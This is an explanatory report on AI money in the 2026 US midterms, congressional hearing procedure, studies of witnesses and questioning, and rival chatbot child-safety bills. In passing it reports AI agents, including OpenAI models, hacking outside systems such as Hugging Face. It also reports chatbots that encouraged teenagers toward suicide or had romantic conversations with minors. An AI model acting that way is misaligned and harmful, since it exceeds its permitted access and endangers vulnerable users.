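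Bores lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by about 5,000 votes. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, dismissed Public First's attempt to find good news in the loss. "You only need to spin when you don't succeed," he said in an article reposted by the advocacy group Encode. Carson replied that Public First would "welcome another fight like Bores" because the race had made AI safety a prominent issue.

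It is hard to credit Leading the Future's ads for the defeat of Bores, who sponsored a law the group disliked. AI groups spent more for him than against him, and Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, put $10 million behind Lasher. The winner is also not obviously someone who will leave AI companies alone. Leading the Future may have been more interested in making an example of Bores.

### The general election

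After New York, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that by October 29 only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on races for safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

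The network's largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina's Senate contest. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, according to Stan. Other counts range from $3.2 million, in federal records cited by Gage, to $4.5 million, in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). By Rouhandeh's count, no other candidate received a third as much from pro-AI groups. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline." Andrews won, becoming the first Democrat South Carolina had elected to the Senate since 1998.

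Leading the Future also lost in North Carolina's 1st District. It had spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican primary. In the general election, Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against her, and she lost to the incumbent Democrat, Don Davis.

Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, according to press reports in November. That is more than Gage's total of $44.4 million for all the pro-safety groups combined, so it presumably includes spending that did not support or oppose particular candidates.

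The table lists the general election candidates Gage singles out in describing how the two networks did. It omits most favorites in safe seats.

| Candidate | Party | Race | Network in support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham | Republican | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Aaron Flint | Republican | Montana 1st | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout | Republican | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | Lost |
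| Jared Moskowitz | Democrat | Florida 25th | Leading the Future | Won |
| Manny Rutinel | Democrat | Colorado 8th | Public First | Won |
| Brian Poindexter | Democrat | Ohio 7th | Public First | Won |
| Bob Brooks | Democrat | Pennsylvania 7th | Public First | Won |
| Scott Wiener | Democrat | California 11th | Public First | Won |
| Pete Ricketts | Republican | Nebraska Senate | Public First | Won |
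| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican | Texas 35th | Public First | Lost |
| Rhett Marques | Republican | Alabama 2nd | Public First | Lost |
| Scott Singer | Republican | Florida 25th | Public First | Lost |
| Alex Mealer | Republican | Texas 9th | Public First | Lost |

All five Democrats won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat the Republican backed by Public First. In these races, a candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source of the AI money did.

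### Whether the money failed

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The general election losses are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they look.

One reason is the national swing to the Democrats. They won both chambers of Congress and took seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Gage puts their House gains at more than 40 seats. Most Republicans in close races would have struggled whoever paid for their ads. In Kansas, AI groups spent only $81,000 to help Senator Roger Marshall, far too little to explain his loss.

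The same swing also makes the record of the industry's opponents look better. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates between them in the general election, and all ten lost. The total is 11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both groups opposed, is counted twice. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and the other was Representative Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles. A Democratic wave can't easily explain his loss, which makes it the most interesting result on the list, though one race proves little.

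A high win rate can be as misleading as a low one. White explains that crypto groups spread small sums among candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards friends and raises the groups' win rates. In 2026, Fairshake's side won all 74 races where it backed a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races.

The same caution applies to White's combined figures for crypto and AI. The side these industries backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive general election races called by November 4, and the industries had spent $74.7 million on those nine. Most of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, where Brown won a return to the Senate, so the figure is very weak evidence about AI groups.

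A network can also shape Congress by helping choose a party's candidates. In a safe district, the primary winner will almost certainly win in November. Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to Sledge. White, in *Election results*, tracked primary spending by crypto and AI groups in 88 seats and found that the groups got the result they wanted in 80. Many of those candidates were probably going to win anyway. Still, even with a loss in South Carolina, the winners take office owing something to their supporters.

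Win rates do not measure deterrence. Molly White, the independent researcher behind these counts, is among those who see the spending partly as a message to other candidates, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). A member who watched $8.1 million go into ads against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, which would be a success for Leading the Future. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune that the money "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote", but "certainly" is too strong because members who decide to keep quiet rarely say so.

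Some evidence suggests the threat was limited. Josh Hawley, Chris Murphy and Lori Trahan had all released new AI liability proposals by the autumn, after Bores had lost. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, a California AI law, won a House seat with Public First's support. Brown's return to the Senate also made the crypto industry's model of campaign spending look less frightening.

However, Leading the Future still had just over $20 million unspent after the election, and it told reporters that "2028 will show who actually cares". A sitting member who plans to run again has to take that seriously.

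### How candidates and officials reacted

Some candidates campaigned against the donors. Andrews gave Graham a nickname for supporting data centers. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who favors AI safeguards, won a June primary while attacking AI super PAC money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Lasher rebuffed OpenAI and Anthropic after winning in New York, although Leading the Future's ads had attacked Lasher's main rival. By October, candidates in both parties were attacking data centers and the AI industry's influence, according to Common Dreams' *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (2026).

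Other candidates went further and pledged to refuse AI money. Such a pledge covers only direct donations from companies' political committees, executives and employees. It doesn't affect super PACs, which give no money to candidates and run ads that candidates have no power to stop.

White's tracker records about $327,000 in direct contributions from crypto and AI donors to Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat in a safe seat, and more than $2.8 million in super PAC support for him. A pledge would have affected only the direct contributions.

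Guardrails Alliance has the more ambitious goal of making AI money "politically toxic", so that even a supportive ad hurts the candidate. South Carolina suggests this can happen. But the effect might favor whichever side hides its donors best, since voters can't object to money they don't know about. It could also hurt groups that want regulation, such as Public First, which depends on Anthropic. White told NPR that the contest between the two networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

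### Polls, data centers and prices

In a September 2026 CNN poll, more than 75 percent of respondents expressed fears or concerns about the growth of AI, according to Rouhandeh. About seven in ten Americans also opposed building data centers in their own communities. People who don't want a data center near their homes may be worried about noise, water or electricity bills, and may still be happy to use AI.

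Gage reports that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers "a crucial or major factor" in their vote. That is a high number for a subject that barely featured in earlier elections, but it does not mean that AI decided those votes, since voters could call several issues major. The poll also doesn't show which candidate voters thought was better on AI, or whether they would have chosen the same candidate anyway. And because it combines AI with data centers, it doesn't separate voters angry about a planned data center from those afraid of losing a job to a chatbot.

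Votes on data centers themselves were much clearer. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Measures usually reach the ballot where residents have already organized against a project, so these places were not typical. Still, the results are hard to dismiss, and they came from Republican areas as well as Democratic ones. According to Semafor's *The year tech started losing*, the backlash surprised both parties.

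The issue of data centers probably helped Democrats in congressional races too. Newsweek scored members of Congress on data centers from one (skeptic) to five (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, so a voter who opposed data centers would usually have found the Democrat more sympathetic.

That advantage is difficult to separate from anger about prices. Voters who believe, as Hawley argues, that data centers raise their electricity bills are voting on the cost of living as well as on AI. Franzen puts the cost of living first among the issues that the new Congress will contest and sees no single Democratic mandate on AI in the results. Republicans would probably have lost some House seats even if data centers had not been an issue, since the president's party has gained House seats in only two midterms since the Second World War, 1998 and 2002.

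## How AI hearings work and who gets to testify

Members of Congress question AI companies in public mainly at committee hearings. Hearings attract press coverage and give members arguments for or against a bill. The people who choose the subject and the witnesses can therefore influence which policies Congress takes seriously, even though a hearing doesn't change the law and Congress can pass a bill without one.

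### The steps of a hearing

The chair of a committee or subcommittee chooses the subject and normally announces the hearing at least a week ahead. The title alone can reveal the chair's view. The House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2026), the transcript of a September 2025 subcommittee hearing, is subtitled "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" The subtitle mocks the idea of letting California's laws set the standard for everyone and omits a third possibility, a federal minimum that states could exceed.

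The chair's staff then invite most of the witnesses. Under the rules of both chambers, the minority party can insist on calling its own witnesses on at least one day of hearings. The two parties usually agree on a split beforehand, and in the House the minority often gets one witness on a panel of four. These rules don't guarantee a place to any particular group outside Congress, so if both parties invite executives, neither has to invite a worker or a customer.

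AI companies have an advantage at hearings because they know their own systems best and have staff in Washington who can prepare a witness quickly. Committee chairs can also choose witnesses who support their views, such as startup founders if they favor light regulation or grieving parents if they favor liability. Members may come away with very different impressions of AI depending on the panel, even if every witness tells the truth.

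Witnesses submit written testimony in advance and usually summarize it aloud in about five minutes. A large company's lawyers and lobbyists can review every line of its witness's testimony. House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose related federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, but do not require a professor to disclose research grants from an AI company.

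Members of the two parties take turns asking questions. In the House, each member normally gets five minutes, including answers, so a witness can use up the time with a long reply. A member can also spend all five minutes on a speech. Lobbyists may suggest questions to congressional aides, and the public has no way of knowing which questions came from them.

Members can send witnesses further questions in writing after the hearing. The replies are often more precise than the spoken answers, but companies have time to draft them carefully, and few reporters read them.

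Most witnesses come voluntarily. If one refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents. In late 2023 the Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the chief executives of Discord, Snap and X for a hearing on the sexual exploitation of children online. Generally, only the chair or a majority of the committee can issue a subpoena, so minority members cannot force a company to testify if the chair does not want to call it.

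Official transcripts appear between two months and two years after a hearing, according to *C-QUERI*, a study of congressional questioning (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025). The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published the transcript of its September 10, 2025, AI hearing the following year. Video is available sooner, but many people see only the short clips that members choose to post.

### The witnesses of 2023 and 2024

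*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. The hearings covered general rules for AI, principles for regulating it, possible legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Senators heard from 21 witnesses over about 15 hours. The table groups the witnesses by Leach's categories.

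| Leach's category | Witnesses | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and three smaller companies |
| Technology industry and research | 3 | Gary Marcus, Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 | Helen Toner, William Saunders |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 | Stuart Russell, Woodrow Hartzog, Jeff Jarvis, David Evan Harris |
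| Media companies and trade groups | 3 | Condé Nast, the News Media Alliance, the National Association of Broadcasters |
| Government | 1 | New Hampshire's secretary of state |

The industry's share of the witnesses is 38 percent counting only the first group. It rises to 52 percent with the three researchers who also had industry ties, and to 62 percent when also including the two former insiders. Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and puts the figure at ten of sixteen, which does not match the study's list of 21. Some witnesses are also hard to categorize. Harris, whom Leach lists as an academic who used to work in civil society, had also worked at Meta.

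A witness's employer does not reliably predict the testimony. Saunders had resigned from OpenAI and criticized it in his testimony. Bengio and Russell had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Counting such people as industry voices would exaggerate the companies' influence.

No witness at the hearings represented a labor union, and none testified as someone harmed by an AI system. Senators could therefore hear in detail what companies hoped to build, along with a good deal of expert criticism, without hearing directly from anyone who had lost a job or money to AI.

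### What witnesses and senators took for granted

Leach read the testimony for recurring themes, marking passages of one to six lines and writing notes on what the speakers assumed about AI. Leach argues that industry witnesses and senators shared the beliefs that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies advance American values.

Sam Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer, but added that OpenAI's systems "aren't yet capable of doing these things". Leach finds that senators often dropped such caution. At the next hearing, Blumenthal spoke of "enormously productive uses" and gave curing cancer as an example. The most extravagant claim came from Russell, an academic, who estimated that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, more than 200 times the value of the US stock market. Leach worries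 that benefits on this scale make almost any present harm seem acceptable, and that few speakers asked who would receive the benefits.

The belief that AI development was inevitable affected policy more directly. Blumenthal acknowledged that some experts wanted a pause in AI development but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Altman presented a choice between releasing AI gradually, so that society could adapt, and building a very powerful system in secret. Leach points out that this left out the option of not building it.

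The appeal to national values also made some rules look foreign. Rijul Gupta, the chief executive of Deep Media, contrasted America's "market-driven approach" with China's state-driven one and Europe's emphasis on rights, and warned senators against copying China. IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI but not for the technology itself. This approach would rule out laws that regulate a frontier model before it has a particular use, such as Hawley and Blumenthal's later testing bill.

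Leach shows convincingly that these ideas were common at the hearings, but the evidence that senators got them from the industry is much weaker. Leach quotes Nvidia's William Dally saying that the AI genie is "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker using the same image, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. At the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons also warned about AI that reinforced the Chinese Communist Party's values, before either Dally or Gupta had testified. The senators may have picked up these ideas from companies elsewhere or from newspapers, or they may have held them already.

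The range of options was also wider than Leach suggests. Altman used the first hearing to propose a federal agency that would license the most capable models. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a legislative framework that included licensing and went considerably further than the "precision regulation" IBM wanted. Leach could answer that a licensing system still assumes companies will keep building more powerful models, and that a large company may welcome a license its smaller rivals cannot get. Both points are fair, but they show that the hearings left out a halt to AI development while still considering strict regulation. In 2026, Bernie Sanders's legislation brought even the idea of a halt back to the Senate.

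There are other reasons not to generalize from the study. Leach looked at only one subcommittee, under two senators unusually willing to regulate AI. Leach coded the testimony alone, so no one checked whether a second reader would find the same themes. Leach also started from theories about how powerful groups shape what other people believe, which makes a researcher more likely to notice examples of it. Leach gives representative quotations but does not count how often each idea came up, compare senators' views before and after the hearings, or link the testimony to any vote.

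### What members' questions reveal

The C-QUERI dataset covers many more hearings in much less depth. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar collected transcripts of 16,130 hearings from 2003 to 2022, with 69,149 witnesses and more than three million statements. They wanted to know whether they could identify a member's party from a question alone.

The researchers' software split each transcript into statements and labeled them as questions or answers. It was trained to tell them apart partly on Reddit forums where people answer strangers' questions, and partly on written questions in the British Parliament. In samples the researchers checked by hand, the software had separated about 94 percent of statements correctly and labeled questions and answers with 87 percent accuracy. They then removed speakers' names and trained a language model to predict the questioner's party.

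The model was right 59 percent of the time. Always guessing the more common party would have been right about 52 percent of the time, so the wording of a question contains only a little information about party. The next table gives the results for the committees most involved in AI policy.

| Committee | Model's accuracy | Always guessing the more common party | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All committees | 59.0% | 51.7% | 7.4 points |
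| House Energy and Commerce | 64.5% | 54.8% | 9.7 points |
| House and Senate Judiciary | 62.5% | 55.2% | 7.4 points |
| Senate Commerce | 61.0% | 60.5% | 0.4 points |

The model correctly classified the questioner as a member of the majority or the minority 59 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always guessing "majority." Witnesses' answers were also nearly useless for identifying the questioner's party.

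These results suggest that it is weak evidence of progress when Republicans and Democrats sound alike at an AI hearing, though reporters often treat it as progress. The evidence is especially weak in the Senate Commerce Committee, where the two parties' questions have long been hard to tell apart. Rudra and colleagues found the same in the House oversight committee, which is known for partisan fights. They suggest that both parties there ask aggressive questions but aim them at different people. In an AI hearing, two senators could likewise be equally tough on a chief executive, one because they think the company's product is dangerous and the other because the company wants regulation.

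Members of Congress ask many questions for reasons other than getting information. The researchers give the example "Isn't it true that your agency failed to act?", which is an accusation. A hostile question is therefore poor evidence that a member will vote for a bill. The member's comments on the bill's text, at the hearing or at a markup, are better evidence.

C-QUERI ends before the hearings Leach studied and does not examine industry influence. But the dataset keeps statements in order and links questions to answers. If researchers extended it to 2026, they could check whether a phrase like "precision regulation" appeared first in company testimony and later in senators' questions, and whether it spread faster among members who had heard that testimony. This would be a much stronger test of Leach's theory than quotations alone.

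### Schumer's closed forums

In autumn 2023, while Blumenthal's subcommittee was holding public hearings, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young hosted nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums". Because the forums were not committee hearings, the organizers could invite whomever they liked and did not have to hold a public question session.

In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, call the Senate's closed meetings on AI a consequential mistake. They had written to Schumer in June 2023 to ask for open meetings and the release of materials from the briefings. They complain that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while reporters and the public could not assess what the executives said. They also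 note that the resulting report emphasized new funding, included little about safeguards and mentioned data centers only once. The new Democratic majority will face the same choice between open and closed meetings in January 2027.

The guest lists for the closed forums were broader than this criticism might suggest. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Chuck Schumer's Senate office, includes the investor Marc Andreessen, Stripe's chief executive, Patrick Collison, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO labor federation's technology institute. By contrast, no union official testified at Blumenthal's public hearings. According to the office's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, the eighth forum brought Bengio together with an Andreessen Horowitz partner and the head of the Machine Intelligence Research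 Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction.

The office also published participants' statements, which provide a partial record of the forums. But the statements don't show which claims senators challenged or how executives responded. Those exchanges would be the most useful part for anyone investigating industry influence.

Hickok and Rotenberg also argue that secrecy helped defeat AI legislation, because the press and public understood too little about the proposals to demand action. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving negotiations. Secrecy seems unlikely to be the main explanation, since Blumenthal's hearings were public and didn't lead to a general AI law either.

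### The case for closed meetings

Some information has to stay secret. On July 11, 2023, Pentagon, intelligence and White House officials gave about 70 senators a classified briefing on AI, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. They could hardly have discussed foreign governments' capabilities in public. Companies have a similar reason to describe an unfixed security flaw in private. The briefing also reached many more senators than a subcommittee hearing, which reaches only a small fraction of the Senate.

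Supporters of closed meetings also say that people speak more honestly in them. A senator can admit to not understanding how a model works without appearing in an opponent's advertisement, and an executive can discuss a failure without affecting the company's share price. But officials are sometimes candid even where reporters can quote them. At a low-profile House subcommittee meeting, Representative Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said, "I don’t have faith in this institution" to put sensible safeguards in place, according to an article posted by Dave Min's House office.

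Secrecy also protects people who want to mislead senators. A company could make an exaggerated claim about China in private, and no outside expert could correct it. The need to protect classified material does not justify keeping everything else secret. The commission that investigated the September 11 attacks also dealt with national security, yet Rotenberg testified before it at a public hearing. Senators could do the same with AI by closing only the parts of a meeting that involve classified material and publishing the rest.

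### Sanders's private briefing

Closed meetings do not always favor industry. On September 16, 2026, Bernie Sanders held a private one-hour briefing for senators of both parties. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reports that the scheduled speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution in AI; and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped investigate how OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026).

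Sanders had already chosen a policy. On September 3, his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced his bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. Hinton and Tegmark were likely to support the view that AI was extremely dangerous, though not necessarily Sanders's solution. At a committee hearing, the other party could have insisted on its own witness, but senators had no such right at a private briefing.

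Sanders also had fewer options than a committee chair. His letter to three AI executives (Sanders, 2026) shows that he was only the ranking member, or senior minority member, of the Senate's health and labor committee, so he could not schedule its hearings. He could still have held a public event, as he had in April when he livestreamed a panel of Chinese and American scientists (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*). A private briefing may have appealed more to Republicans who were worried about AI but did not want to appear on camera with him.

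As he left the September meeting, Hinton said Congress had perhaps a year to set limits on AI, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). He also proposed requiring off switches in advanced models, but Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected that this could affect innovation. Tegmark thought lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously and called for an "FDA for AI", a regulator modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*).

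Less than two weeks after the briefing, bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce legislation before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

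## The hearings of 2025 and 2026 and what followed

### Sam Altman in 2023 and 2025

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given the Senate two nearly opposite answers on whether companies should need government permission to release powerful AI models.

Altman first testified on May 16, 2023, before Richard Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee. The evening before, he spoke at a dinner for about 60 House members hosted by Ted Lieu and Mike Johnson, who later became Speaker. At the hearing, Altman proposed a federal agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license of a company that broke safety rules. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers.

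Senators were mostly welcoming. Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with Congress to regulate them. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new agency. Altman said he loved his current job but offered to send other names. If Congress had created the agency and accepted his offer, a company would have helped choose its own regulator. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licensing in their legislative framework that September, but no licensing law followed.

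Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Republicans now held the majority, and Ted Cruz chaired. The other witnesses were executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Cruz asked how harmful a European-style system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He told Maria Cantwell that government technical standards could be helpful but were not necessary. Cruz also asked about a ten-year "learning period" without broad state AI laws. Altman was not sure what that meant but liked the idea of a single, light-touch federal approach. House Republicans published their ten-year moratorium a few days later.

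The senators' questions had changed as much as Altman's answers. In 2023 they mostly asked what AI might do to elections, jobs, artists and children. In 2025 many asked what the companies needed to stay ahead of China, such as electricity, chips and faster building permits. Part of the difference comes from the committees, since the Judiciary Committee deals with legal rights and the Commerce Committee with industry. Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the AI companies, also testified in 2023, but no critic did in 2025.

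Altman's two positions are hard to reconcile, because a license that the government can refuse is a form of prior approval. A cynical explanation is that he asked for regulation while Congress seemed likely to regulate and opposed it once that threat had passed. A more generous one is that delay looked riskier after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025. Either way, officials cannot treat a chief executive's testimony as a lasting commitment.

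In September 2026 Hawley invited Altman to a hearing on AI agents that had hacked outside systems, but Altman declined. Roll Call reports that OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before and that it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of Congress. Those meetings may well have been useful to the members, but the public could not hear what OpenAI told them.

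### Meta's researchers and the parents

Marsha Blackburn called two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, before a Judiciary subcommittee on September 9, 2025. They testified that Meta's lawyers had suppressed research into harm to children who used the company's virtual reality products. Meta denied the claim and said it had approved nearly 180 studies related to those products since 2022, including some on young people's safety.

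The hearing was about headsets, but the accusation matters for AI policy because Meta also runs chatbots. If a company can keep its safety research secret, officials who rely on voluntary disclosure may never learn about the worst results. Meta cannot rebut the accusation by citing the number of studies it approved, because the researchers complained about what happened to particular findings.

Congress had heard a similar account in 2021 from Frances Haugen, another former employee of the company. Blackburn and Blumenthal introduced the Kids Online Safety Act a few months later. The Senate passed a version by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*), but the House never voted on it.

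A week after the Meta hearing, on September 16, Hawley chaired a session of another Judiciary subcommittee on harm from AI chatbots. Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine each testified about a teenage son who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Garcia's son used Character.AI, and Raine's used ChatGPT. A third parent testified anonymously, and the panel also included experts from the American Psychological Association and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group.

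Garcia and Raine had already sued the companies, so the main facts were public. Five days before the hearing, the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies to provide information about their companion chatbots. Hawley had opened an inquiry into Meta in August, after Reuters revealed that the company's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta said it had removed those passages from the guidelines.

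On the day of the parents' hearing, OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages and give teenagers a more restricted version of ChatGPT. In late October, Character.AI said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The hearing probably added to the pressure on both companies, but the lawsuits and the federal inquiry also gave them reasons to act.

Other senators asked for information instead of new rules. In December 2025, Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, led a letter from four senators to eight AI companies, which did not have to answer. The senators asked the companies to commit to timely safety disclosures when they release models and to long-term research on how chatbots affect users' wellbeing. They compared the disclosures to nutrition labels (Office of Sen. Katie Britt, *U.S. Senators Katie Britt,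 Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies*, 2025).

### The GUARD Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, six weeks after the parents testified. It would ban minors from using AI companions and forbid any chatbot from having sexual conversations with minors or encouraging them to kill themselves. As introduced, the bill set fines of up to $100,000 and required chatbots to tell users regularly that they were not talking to a human.

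The bill would require providers of AI companions to verify their users' ages, possibly with government identification. By May 2026 it had 19 co-sponsors (13 Democrats and six Republicans), according to the Miami Herald's *Chatbot bills look to address safety fears as midterms loom* (2026).

In March 2026 Hawley was still pressing for a markup. He doubted Congress could agree on anything if it could not agree to keep chatbots from targeting children, according to Axios' *Sen. Hawley says AI profits don't justify "destroying children's lives"*. He spoke on the day a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about social media addiction, and he hoped the verdict would be a "wake-up call to Congress". The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved his bill about a month later.

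Several senators who voted for it had doubts. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, raised "potential privacy and security risks" in the age checks. A company that collects identity documents is a target for hackers. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor may have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, some of which people had submitted to prove their age.

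Cruz said the bill "still needs some revisions" and argued that its ban on companions would reach every chatbot. The bill's definition of a companion includes systems that simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" or pretend to be a character. Maddie Daly of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Miami Herald that this could cover an airline's customer service bot programmed to sound sympathetic. Hawley presumably does not want to keep a 16-year-old from using such a bot, so narrower wording would do little to weaken his bill.

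NetChoice, a trade association whose members include OpenAI, Google and Meta, objects to age verification itself, arguing that it violates users' right to access speech. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. But that law concerned material that states may already keep from minors. Most chatbot conversations are lawful for teenagers, so a court could accept the age checks and still strike down the ban. NetChoice's members also have a commercial reason to object, because age checks cost money and drive some users away.

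### Cruz's rival bill

Days before voting for Hawley's GUARD Act, Cruz introduced the CHATBOT Act with Schatz. Cruz's bill relies on parents to supervise children, while Hawley's bars minors from some products. The table compares the two bills.

| Question | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Hawley and Blumenthal | Cruz and Schatz |
| Main rule for minors | No AI companions | "Family accounts" that let parents control use |
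| Which chatbots it covers | Companions for the ban; all chatbots for sexual content and encouragement of suicide | All, with exceptions such as customer service and education |
| Targeted advertising to minors | No rule | Banned |
| Committee action in 2026 | Judiciary approved it in April | Commerce approved a package with family accounts in August |

Family accounts would be compulsory for children under 13, with parental consent and high safety settings by default. They suit families where a parent has the time and knowledge to manage them. They would do less for teenagers whose parents do not know the chatbot exists. Hawley's ban would not depend on parents, but it would also take AI companions away from teenagers who use them harmlessly.

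Cruz's list of exceptions avoids the problem of the airline bot. But Tori Hirsch, a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, said that listing what a law exempts can imply that it covers everything else. Congress would have to update the list as companies found new uses for chatbots.

Committee staff said the CHATBOT Act drew on recent hearings and advice from parents' advocates, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts*. They also said they expected to change the text, which AI companies had seen. Showing companies a draft is normal and can catch technical mistakes, but it also gives them a chance to weaken the bill before the public reads it. Even so, neither Cruz's bill nor Hawley's had industry support in May.

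John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, both already co-sponsors of Cruz's bill, introduced another in June (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). In July, Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced a bill to require parental safeguards on AI companion chatbots and ban romantic exchanges with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots*, 2026). All these senators wanted to protect children from chatbots, but each new bill gave leaders another text to reconcile before a vote.

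### Why the bills stalled

At the GUARD Act's markup, Durbin complained that on the Senate floor there was "a consistent pattern of Big Tech stopping us cold in our tracks." This is plausible, since the companies oppose bills on children's safety and deepfakes and spend heavily on lobbying. But such bills die elsewhere too. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, on sexually explicit deepfakes, in January 2026, and the House had still not taken it up in November, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). The Senate also passed a children's privacy bill in March.

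A sponsor who cannot get scheduled floor time can ask the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, but a single objection defeats the request. On September 30, 2026, Cruz alone blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Cruz and Blackburn had long argued over how to regulate AI, and his objection fits that dispute. It is not by itself evidence that a company asked him to object.

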